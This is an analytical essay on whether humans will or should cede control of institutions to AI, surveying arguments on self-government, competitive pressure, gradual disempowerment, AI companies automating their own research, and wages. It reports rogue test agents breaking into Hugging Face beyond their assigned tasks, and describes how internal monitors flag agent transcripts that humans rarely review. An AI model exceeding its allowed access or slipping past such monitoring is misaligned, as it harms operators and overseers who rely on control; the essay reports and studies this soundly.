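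Ball made a related case in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, which he adapted the next month into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him: "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy." He says people in the industry agree that a handover will happen because they believe it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He complained that the industry has no positive vision of its institutional future. He hopes people will use AI to expand their abilities, becoming "a man expanded" without handing over control.

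Some of the benefits of self-government are social. Hartzog and Silbey (2026), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, argue that people who take part in institutions form bonds, broaden their perspectives and become more committed to a shared goal. They think AI systems undermine these benefits by cutting decision-making short and isolating people from one another. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, notes that the two law professors blame the design of these systems, and that their examples of institutions include universities, the free press and the rule of law. But they are writing about current designs, which engineers might improve. Bonds and broader perspectives are also effects of self-government, and if a choir or a football club provided them just as well, someone who valued self-government only for these effects would have no reason to keep it.

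Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in the 1830s that he did not know whether American juries were useful to the people whose cases they decided, but he was sure that they were very good for the jurors. He called the jury a free school. A defendant whom a jury wrongly convicts might object that the jurors' education does not justify the harm done to him.

Another problem for this argument is that most people do very little governing. They vote every few years or not at all, and a machine could take over the finance ministry without changing their weekday routine. Defenders can reply that many more people take part in school boards, trade unions and parish councils, and that being able to stand for office matters even for someone who never does. Both answers are reasonable, but they suggest that people would lose much more if machines took over local life than if they took over a distant ministry.

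People govern only if they can do it badly and others have to live with the result. They could still hold passionate debates in a real chamber while a machine quietly prevented any harm, but that protection would probably spoil the activity. Members of a school debating society know that no law depends on their vote, and few would accept the society as a substitute for parliament. Those who value self-government for its own sake therefore cannot promise that better institutions will eventually remove the harm it can do.

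### How people might keep hold of their institutions

Ball set out his principles in August 2026, writing for himself and not for OpenAI. His main principle is that human political, social and economic institutions should keep the leading role in directing world affairs, even if they change in ways that would look alien today. He follows the founders of the United States, who did not trust written limits on power, or "parchment barriers", and so set ambitious people and institutions to check one another. Ball wants no single actor or small group to be able to dominate the rest, but he also opposes the most radical decentralisation because it could let any malicious individual easily harm millions.

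Ball wants the law to favour individuals and small organisations where possible, and collective action to be limited to a small class of serious risks. He also proposes "bounded legibility", under which others must be able to trace an AI system's high-stakes actions to a responsible human or human-controlled organisation when those actions affect bystanders' safety or property. But he also wants people to be free to use AI anonymously in many settings, and he admits that these principles are in some tension.

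Bounded legibility would have helped in the hospital whose board gave the nursing rosters to software. If an exhausted nurse gave a patient the wrong drug, the family would know whom to sue, and the board would have a reason to check the rosters. But the rule would not bring back anyone who could write a better roster, and a legal duty alone preserves only formal authority.

It may also take effect too late. The Crimson reports that in July 2026 hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ball himself cites the incident as evidence that agents can exceed their assigned tasks in ways that operators neither anticipated nor authorised. People could trace these agents to a company, but only after the break-in. Prevention would depend mostly on his balance of power, and his principles offer a general direction for that but not yet a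 design.

### The price in lives

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. An automatic warning device instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend, but an overworked air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. The cargo crew followed the device and the Russian crew obeyed the controller, so both planes descended and collided. All 71 people on board died, many of them schoolchildren. If both crews had followed the device, the planes would very probably have missed each other.

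Defenders of self-government do not have to accept those deaths. Aviation authorities later clarified that pilots should follow the device when it conflicts with a controller, and people can still change that rule. Nobody disputed the purpose of the task the authorities delegated. Deaths result from self-government itself when people decide what they want and choose something that kills some of them.

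In 1995 the United States Congress repealed the national speed limit and left the matter to the states, most of which raised their limits. Friedman, Hedeker and Richter (2009) estimated that the higher limits caused 12,545 deaths between 1995 and 2005 (range roughly 8,700 to 16,400). Perhaps Americans valued the time they saved enough to justify these deaths, in which case a machine that served their values might have made the same choice. But suppose they were wrong, and a wiser ruler would have kept the old limit. Someone who puts self-government first has to say that the decision was still theirs to make, and that the ruler could publish the figures and argue with them but not overrule them.

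That is much easier to say about people who had a vote, but some of the dead were children, and some had presumably opposed the higher limits. The claim to self-government is weaker still when a country's decisions mostly harm foreigners, as in a war, because the victims had no part in making them. People who would keep control even when it does more harm therefore need to explain why those harmed should accept it, and "we decided" is a poor explanation to people who had no part in the decision.

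Ball writes that no amount of scientific discovery, technological progress or economic growth would be worth the loss of long-run individual autonomy. But scientific discoveries include cures, and if a machine in charge would cure a cancer ten years sooner, keeping control might mean millions more deaths. Few people would choose to keep control no matter how many people died, and at the extreme the choice makes no sense, since no one would be left to govern themselves. The position is more plausible as a claim that self-government is worth a great deal, including some lives, though its defenders rarely say how many.

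### Is there a stable alternative?

Opponents of a handover also need a workable way to keep people in charge. Mowshowitz sees none that would last, except not building superintelligence. He says most AI companies talk vaguely about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps the new AI systems, will work something out.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, as Mowshowitz summarises him, would keep people in charge by using AI systems to monitor and control other AI systems. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak accepts that the world is not on course for this and that people would quickly lose control on the present path.

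Aligned AI systems need more than a lead over misaligned ones to keep people safe. Suppose the aligned systems become capable of endangering the world in January and the misaligned ones reach the same level in July. People would still be safe in August only if the aligned systems had spent those six months strengthening defences, so that the world was harder to endanger. Slower progress would leave more time for that work. Mowshowitz says that Barak's plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. People who rely on machines to tell them what other machines are doing may also keep the right to intervene without knowing when to use it.

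Other opponents of a handover have offered partial answers. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to report how much of the relevant work they have automated, so that governments can see a handover coming. Landemore's assembly could decide how fast progress should be, but it would need the cooperation of companies and governments to enforce its decision, because it would be independent of both. The safety researcher Jan Leike has disavowed the consensus that Ball describes, but that does not stop anyone else. Teslo reports that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them, because they feel unable to stop on their own.

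Zhou's essay suggests instead that stability may be the wrong thing to ask for. Democracies have never maintained themselves automatically. They have survived coups and demagogues because people kept defending them, and an arrangement that could never collapse would be the permanent peace that Zhou fears. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a guarantee of stability, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence, which, unlike a military ruler, would not grow old or depend on other people's help.

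Mowshowitz's objection does not refute the moral case for self-government, and his one exception is a way of keeping control. But if people can stay in charge only by not building superintelligence, they also give up whatever cures and protection it would have brought, and they have to persuade every company and country capable of building it not to. Ball hopes to avoid that choice. He argues that believers in the silent consensus have overestimated how quickly AI displaces people, since today's systems have caused far less unemployment than those believers would probably have predicted. But he concedes that he could be wrong, and told his Harvard audience that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window."

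## The case that competition will take control away regardless

Some writers expect competition from autonomous AI companies to take control away from people. If they are right, whether people should hand over control may not matter much, because firms and states that keep people in charge will lose customers, money or wars to those that don't. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, gives a reason for the sense of inevitability that Ball criticised. He says it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but for decades the most successful organisations have been those most willing to trade with "the future of the machine world". He thinks these organisations end up bringing that future about faster, whatever their original goals. This is the impression of someone inside one of them, but there is also an argument for it.

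### Why two firms might both automate

Suppose, using invented figures, two insurers employ people to set prices and decide claims. If both keep these people, each owner makes 10 million pounds a year. If only one insurer replaces them with AI, it cuts its prices and takes many of the other's customers, so its owner makes 14 million and the other owner makes 4 million. If both automate, they cut prices to compete with each other, and each owner makes 8 million.

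| | Insurer B keeps people | Insurer B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer A keeps people** | A makes 10, B makes 10 | A makes 4, B makes 14 |
| **Insurer A automates** | A makes 14, B makes 4 | A makes 8, B makes 8 |

A makes 4 more by automating, whatever B does. If B keeps its people, A makes 14 by automating and 10 by not. If B automates, A makes 8 by automating and 4 by not. The same is true for B, so both automate and make 8, although each would make 10 if both kept their people. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep people would not help by itself, because each owner would gain 4 by breaking it.

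A law that stopped both insurers from automating these decisions would leave each owner with 10. Making insurers pay for the harm their software does, such as wrongly refusing a claim, could also work if the cost was high enough. An expected liability of 5 would cut what an insurer makes by automating from 14 to 9 if the other kept its people, and from 8 to 3 if the other automated too. Keeping its people would make it 10 in the first case and 4 in the second, so both insurers would keep them. With a liability of 3, an insurer would still make more by automating, 11 rather than 10 or 5 rather than 4, so both would automate and each owner would end up with 5 instead of 8.

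Customers could also reverse the result by paying an insurer 5 more for human decisions. The insurer would then make 15 or 9 if it kept its people and 14 or 8 if it automated. But customers would have to know who was really deciding, because an insurer whose staff signed whatever the software proposed could collect the extra 5 and still save on staff.

Automation isn't necessarily bad. The owners lose 2 each, but their customers get cheaper insurance, which is why governments usually encourage competition. If the software saved enough money, both owners might make 12 after automating and not want to stop. The staff would lose their jobs either way, and their preferences aren't part of the calculation.

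### The power of being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who lose their jobs to AI could also lose control of their society. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states currently give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees this. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. If these systems needed people less, both kinds of influence would weaken. The systems also already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI would pursue those things more effectively than people do. Because the systems affect one another, a loss of influence in one would worsen losses in the others. If people lost enough influence, they might eventually be unable even to feed themselves.

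The argument depends on the difference between explicit and implicit control. Explicit control is what people do deliberately, such as voting, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. Implicit control comes from being needed. A king who wanted an army had to keep enough men fed and willing to fight, even if he cared nothing for them. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit control may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

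In the economy, the two kinds of control support each other. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. If AI did most of the work, much of labour's share would go to whoever owned the machines (whether wages would fall that far is disputed), and ordinary customers would have less influence over what firms made. Strikes would also lose their force. Several things besides competition between firms would speed up the change. An employer can copy software in minutes but needs years to train a person, and pays payroll taxes only on the person. Students may also avoid a profession that they expect machines to take over, leaving employers with fewer people to hire.

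Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a system in which beliefs, customs and works of art compete to spread. A belief that destroyed the communities holding it used to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on the harm it could do. But AI systems can now write, recommend and learn from cultural material, so a harmful idea might one day spread without people. The paper's example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from another company. People did most of the spreading, though, so this is weak evidence that culture can spread without them.

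Like Ball, they start from the state's dependence on soldiers, officials and taxpayers. They add that laws drafted and interpreted by AI might become too complicated for citizens to use without more AI. They also compare a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and have less need to please their citizens. The evidence from oil is mixed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), using data going back to 1800, found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries less democratic. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But Norwegians still pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway can't show what happens when a state no longer needs its people.

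### Comfortable or destitute

People might live well and keep their wealth, or even grow richer through shares or a basic income, while their relative influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They compare it to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have used modern technology to produce and share more of their art but have little influence over the states around them. This kind of loss would be easy to miss because incomes, crime figures and public services might all be improving.

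In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy grew. For example, the owners of data centres might outbid farmers for water and electricity until food became unaffordable. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher quoted in the paper, wrote in 2024 that, in his own judgement, there was an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction.

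The step from relative to absolute disempowerment needs more support than the paper gives it. People who own land and power stations could sell to the data centres and grow rich as prices rise. They would become destitute only if they lost their property or the state stopped protecting it. The paper cites Millidge's observation that owning capital did not save England's landed aristocracy from losing power to industrialists. But few aristocrats went hungry, so their history is a better example of relative disempowerment than of absolute.

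### How one loss could lead to others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters who lost economic power might not be able to use the state to get it back, because power in one part of society can damage another part as easily as repair it. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence legislators and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profited from replacing people could do the same, and would have more money to spend on it as they replaced more people.

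A remedy for one loss of control may also cause another. Suppose that most people lose their jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can then buy things again, but they now depend on the state for income, and the state no longer depends on their taxes. Likewise, a law against manipulative AI entertainment would protect people from the companies but give officials more power over what everyone watches.

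Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Many of them depend on the state and do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. This suggests that explicit control can protect a group whose labour nobody needs. It may protect a whole population less well, because pensioners are supported by workers who pay taxes and expect to draw pensions themselves.

### The companies that automate their own research

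AI companies are handing their own research over to AI faster than most firms have handed over any of their work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by Apollo Research, divides this handoff into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. The companies have gone furthest in handing over the first of these. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, compared with the 80 per cent that The Next Web reported in June in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour.

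In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures meant to show the public how much of the company's research AI was doing. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though none of it was fully autonomous. The company was using Claude to measure how much it relied on Claude, so any systematic error in the model's ratings would carry over into the result.

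Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve it. Pistillo and colleagues treat the growth in Claude-led work as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, such as whether a model is safe. The growth doesn't show that, since people still approve the work. Pistillo and colleagues also report that people still set the general direction and decide whether to train or release a model. In one Anthropic project, however, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful task left for a person was choosing the direction.

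People review very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, or one or two in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read about 50, or roughly one in every one to two million. This proportion is less alarming than it sounds, because the monitors ranked those 50 as the most urgent. The danger is that the monitors will miss something, and no company has published a test of whether its human reviewers would catch what the monitors miss. People can also be slow to act when the monitors work. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and someone began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

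Human review becomes harder to justify as everything else speeds up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 80 on work and 20 on human review. If AI does the work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, 20 of them on review. Halving the review would have shortened the original project by 10 per cent, but it shortens the faster one by 36 per cent. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the leading companies expect AI agents to be developing their own successors without any human involvement in 2027 or 2028.

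These figures show how quickly the companies are handing over research, but not why. Engineers might let Claude write their code because it is convenient, and would perhaps do so even if their company had no rivals. The companies' statements about stopping are better evidence of competitive pressure. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called for a verifiable way to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. But according to the website The State of AI, the company would not commit to stopping alone because it reasoned, as the owner of either insurer could have, that this would change who was ahead and achieve little else.

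### What would carry society from one stage to the next?

A company can replace its programmers in a year, but it is much less clear how a democracy would come to ignore its voters. People would have to take each step toward that outcome, and others would have to fail to stop them. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) complains that accounts of AI catastrophe rarely set out such steps, and tries to map them for six risks, including a gradual loss of control.

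In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička makes the most detailed version of this criticism. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, in which automation weakens workers, which leads to more automation. He says they leave out feedback in the other direction, in which layoffs anger voters, who elect a government that restricts layoffs. He wants an account of the social mechanisms, the recurring processes through which people and institutions influence how a technology spreads.

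Organised resistance is one such mechanism. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. He also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that the loss of control would be global, because countries differ so much. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control over companies.

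The historical cases support both sides. The screenwriters won because the studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of implicit control to disappear. The Luddites lost after the government sent thousands of troops against them. A future government might not need troops, because Kulveit and colleagues think a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. Much therefore depends on whether people resist while they are still needed. They are less likely to do so if they lose control gradually, because there is never an obvious moment to begin.

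Jedlička answers that people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. He calls a sudden change in society that people bring about because they believe superhuman AI is coming a "social singularity". A belief can also bring about the very event it predicts. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Whether talk of inevitability could have the same effect depends on the figures. With the original figures, each insurer automates regardless of what it expects its rival to do. But suppose customers distrusted whichever insurer automated first, so that it made only 9 instead of 14. Neither owner would then want to go first, since keeping people would earn 10, but each would still automate if he expected the other to. Persuading both owners that automation was inevitable would then be enough to make it happen.

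Jedlička accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that his list of mechanisms is not a predictive model. His criticism is strongest against the claim that people will lose control whatever they do. Kulveit and colleagues make a weaker claim. They describe a substantial risk and think people can still intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

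### Could owners and states agree to stop?

Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma without a law. Suppose the two insurers face their choice every year, and each will keep its people for as long as the other does. An owner who automates gains 4 in the first year, then loses 2 in every later year because the rival automates too. If the owner values a pound next year at a fraction *d* of a pound now, the later losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*). These losses are smaller than the gain only if *d* is below two-thirds, so only an owner with a discount rate above 50 per cent a year would break the agreement. But this assumes that each can see whether the other has automated, and that the first to automate does not drive the other out of business. AI companies have less reason for restraint if, as Pistillo and colleagues report, they expect an early advantage to grow into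 "a durable lead in AI itself".

Competitors can also ask for a law that binds them all. In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Wedgwood, petitioned Parliament to limit children's working hours because competition prevented them from doing it voluntarily. Parliament brought the potteries under the Factory Acts the following year. Something similar began among AI companies in 2026. In July, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In September, company leaders also called for pacing and promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes this promise but warns that it may achieve little if the evaluators' findings don't affect decisions.

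AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) describes a further proposal from Amodei, reported by Axios, for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies would use regulation for their own benefit. His suspicion is reasonable, since a law against automation would also raise the two insurers' profits at their customers' expense. But a company can profit from a rule that protects the public, as the potteries may have done.

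Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may fall behind countries that don't. Evasion would be easier than it was in the potteries, because an inspector could count the children at work but cannot see whether a research director thought before signing. To check, Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies list the decisions that only people may make, slip deliberately flawed AI proposals in among the real ones, and report how many of the flawed ones people rejected. American airport security already tests its staff this way, by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray screens.

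The argument about countries is weaker than the one about firms. An insurer that loses money for long enough goes bankrupt, but a country that grows more slowly usually survives. Western Europeans have been poorer on average than Americans for decades but have kept their longer holidays. A military rival with much better AI would be harder to ignore, so the outcome may depend on how large the gap in AI is and how hostile the rival is.

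Experts do not seem to regard competition as unmanageable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition between AI developers or states at 16.6 per cent, among the five most severe risks. With pragmatic safeguards, five risks still had a chance above 10 per cent, but competition was not one of them. The survey counted a loss of more than 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe, and its question on competition was mainly about the rushed release of unsafe systems, so it is weak evidence about a slow loss of control over several decades.

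## The case that people will keep much of the work and power

Competition may push firms to automate, but they can do so only as fast as they can reorganise around the machines. People who doubt a general surrender often expect this reorganisation to take decades. Some also argue that people will still be worth employing even when machines are better at everything, or that patients, worshippers and voters will still want human doctors, clergy and politicians.

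### Slow institutions

When factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric power, they usually kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building, and gained little. They took about 40 years to learn that each machine could have its own motor, which let them rebuild the factory around an assembly line. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in much the same way. They call AI "normal" because they think that, like electricity and the internet, it will transform society only after companies have built products with it, people have learned to use them, and organisations and laws have adapted. They expect this to take decades, however quickly the models improve.

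In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) says that even software companies, which adopted AI early, have hardly begun to adapt. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that the rest was finding out what customers need and testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding ten times as fast and nothing else changed, a 100-hour project would still take about 70 hours.

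Employers also need machines they can rely on. An AI system that scores 70 per cent on a test might get the same 70 per cent of tasks right every time, so an employer could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, so somebody would have to check all its work. Narayanan's team found that most tests don't distinguish between the two. The accuracy of leading models rose steeply over roughly two years, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

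Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, concede that advanced AI is transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. A year earlier, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the field was nowhere close to automating AI research, and had admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. But they argued that most of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials that take ten years no matter who discovers the drug, so their case never relied on the models ceasing to improve.

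They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. But those agents were older than the models Anthropic and OpenAI released in November, and a gap can widen even while AI improves at both kinds of task.

The comparison with electricity may also understate how fast AI will spread. An AI system can advise a firm on how to use it, which an electric motor could not do. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start, without having to persuade existing departments to change. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

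Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the speed of change, their argument is mainly about when people will lose work. Factory owners took 40 years to reorganise, but they did eventually get rid of their steam engines. A delay of several decades would protect a 50-year-old accountant until she retired, but her granddaughter would still have little basis for deciding whether to study accountancy. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after the period they describe. Kapoor and colleagues also hope to shorten some of the delays that protect people's jobs, for instance by making drug trials faster.

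Their argument about power is partly a recommendation. Narayanan compares future workers to crane operators, who let the machine do the lifting but decide where the load goes. He thinks a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian even if the systems were aligned, and that preventing it will take policy and hard political work. That is a good reason to resist such a world, but weaker evidence that people will succeed. A forum post, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, points to an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. An executive who did that would keep formal authority over the company but have much less control than a crane operator has over the load.

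### A use for everyone, at ten cents an hour

An older economic argument would apply even after every firm had finished adapting. It depends on comparative advantage. You have a comparative advantage in a task if you give up less than others do by doing it, even if you are worse than them at everything. Susskind (2025), in *What will remain for people to do*, asks readers to imagine that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to slower people, because each hour he spent knitting would be an hour away from football.

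Here is the same argument with a machine that is far better than a person at making both of two goods.

| | Units of A in an hour | Units of B in an hour | Units of A forgone to make one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine** | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| **Person** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In an hour, a machine can make 100 units of A or 10 of B, while a person can make one unit of either. Each B made by machine means ten fewer A, but each B the person makes means only one fewer, so she should make B. As long as machines make some of each good, one B trades for ten A, because at any other price their owners would switch them all to the more profitable good. If a machine-hour costs 1 dollar, ten A cost 10 cents, so she earns 10 cents an hour making B. She would earn only 1 cent making A.

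If A and B are all she needs, ten cents an hour leaves her better off than before the machines arrived. It buys ten units of A or one of B, while an hour's work used to get her only one of either. But she also needs somewhere to live, and machines can't make land. If a room and food cost 5 dollars a day, she would have to work 50 hours a day to pay for them. The economic historian Gregory Clark made a similar point about horses in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). Britain's working horses could have kept their jobs after the engine arrived if their wage had been low enough, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

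Comparative advantage can thus secure a use for human labour without securing a living wage, and sometimes it secures neither. If a machine needs six minutes to explain the job to her and check the result, it could make the unit of B itself in that time, so nobody would gain by employing her even for nothing. The same is true if she spoils more than 10 cents' worth of material in an hour, or takes up floor space that a machine could use to make ten times as much. A legal minimum wage above 10 cents would also end the job.

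Susskind makes the same concession about wages. He notes that economic models differ on what happens as machines improve, and that in some, including his own, wages fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. More optimistic models assume that the economy keeps creating new tasks in which people have the comparative advantage.

### Wages when machines can do all the essential work

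In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen in the long run if computing power kept growing and computers could do every kind of valuable work given enough of it. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which people may value but growth doesn't require. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work, while crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

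He shows that machines would eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people might do some of it alongside them. Leaving an essential job entirely to people, as trading countries sometimes leave a product to each other, would limit production. If machines made all the cars and people made all the tyres, for example, the fixed number of people would limit the number of cars. Tyres would grow more expensive until somebody put machines to work on them too.

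In the simplest version of his model, all work is essential and everyone has the same skills. Output is then

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *cH*),

where *Q* is the total computing power, *H* is the number of people, *c* is the computing power that one person's work saves, and *A* is the output from each unit of computing power. A person's wage is *Ac*. In the example with the two goods, *c* is a tenth of a machine and *A* is a dollar an hour, which again gives 10 cents.

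People's share of all income is *cH*/(*Q* + *cH*). If 100 people work alongside 90 machines, the people do the work of ten more machines and receive 10 per cent of the income. With 990 machines, they would still earn 10 cents an hour each, but their share would be 1 per cent. As machines multiply, the share approaches zero, though nobody's pay falls. Supplementary work left to people pays even less relative to the computing it would save, because firms would automate it if it paid more.

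Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and earn their old wages. This assumes they could still get the resources they used before, but they would have to outbid data centres for any farmland and electricity they needed. Restrepo accepts that the argument about wages then fails, but replies that AI would help to expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that wages and rents together would still rise. The rents, however, would go to landlords, not tenants.

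Some workers can also lose a lot even if the total rises. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. But if it is plentiful and firms lack only a method that works, pay can drop suddenly when somebody finds one. Workers with no other task left to move to would be hit hardest. A specialist who had earned a high salary while machines could do everything except her job would see her pay fall to the cost of the computing that replaced her.

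In this economy, people would keep more of the work than of the power. Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include decision-making, policing and national security, all of which machines would learn to do. His examples of supplementary work include judging, hotel work and customer support. People might therefore still run restaurants after machines had taken over government. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that they would not be missed in the economy he imagines.

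### Wanting a human being

Restrepo's limit on wages depends on his assumption that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a machine had the combined skills of the best therapists and was available at any hour. He also asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a better doctor because it was a machine. Most parents surely wouldn't, but someone who wants a priest to hear her confession may not accept a machine, however good it is. If enough customers refuse every substitute, pay for such work can rise with their incomes instead of being capped at the cost of a machine.

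Susskind offers several reasons why people might want a person, not a machine, to do some kinds of work. They may find a painting more beautiful because a person made it, or enjoy watching an athlete do what other people cannot. Someone at the end of life may want a companion who feels her suffering and doesn't just recognise it. Machines can already detect emotions well, but Susskind sees no progress towards machines that feel them. Other reasons are moral, such as the belief that only a person can take responsibility for a prison sentence, or that a defendant deserves a judge who shares the human condition.

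How much work this could support depends on the share of their income people spend on it. If Americans spent 5 per cent of a roughly 30-trillion-dollar economy on services they wanted from a human being, they would spend 1.5 trillion dollars. Divided among about 160 million workers, and ignoring other costs, that is about 9,400 dollars a year each, which is not enough to live on in most of the country. If the economy became ten times as large and the share stayed the same, each worker would get about 94,000 dollars. As machines made people richer, a smaller share of their income would be enough to provide a decent wage.

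That share could easily fall. A person with ten times the income doesn't have ten times as many evenings for concerts. Audiences also favor the best performers, so very few people who play sport make a living from it. Care is more promising, because a nurse can comfort only a few patients at a time. But much of what nurses do, such as measuring doses, matters to patients only for its results. Susskind doubts that people will always prefer a human, however much better machines become, and thinks they might even develop a taste for art made by machines. Many people say they would keep machines out of certain jobs, but that doesn't show how much extra they would pay for a human.

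Customers also need money to pay for human services. Suppose a town's machines belong to a few owners, who spend 1 million dollars a year on singing lessons, massages and other human services. The workers spend a fifth of their wages on such services from one another and the rest on food and other goods that machines make. The owners' spending provides 1 million dollars in wages, the workers' spending adds another 200,000, then 40,000, and so on, and total wages come to 1 million/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25 million dollars. If the owners spent nothing, the total would be zero. The singing teacher and the masseur could still swap lessons for massages, but neither could buy machine-made bread. The government could give everyone some of the machines' income, as Restrepo suggests, so that people could afford to hire one another. Without such a policy, or widespread ownership of the machines, their jobs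 would depend on the owners' tastes.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Human life in a post-AGI world*, expects more leisure but no mass unemployment, because many jobs will still need people and because of comparative advantage. But comparative advantage could keep people employed at 10 cents an hour. Only the jobs that need people offer much hope of good pay, and only if customers can afford to pay a person to do them.

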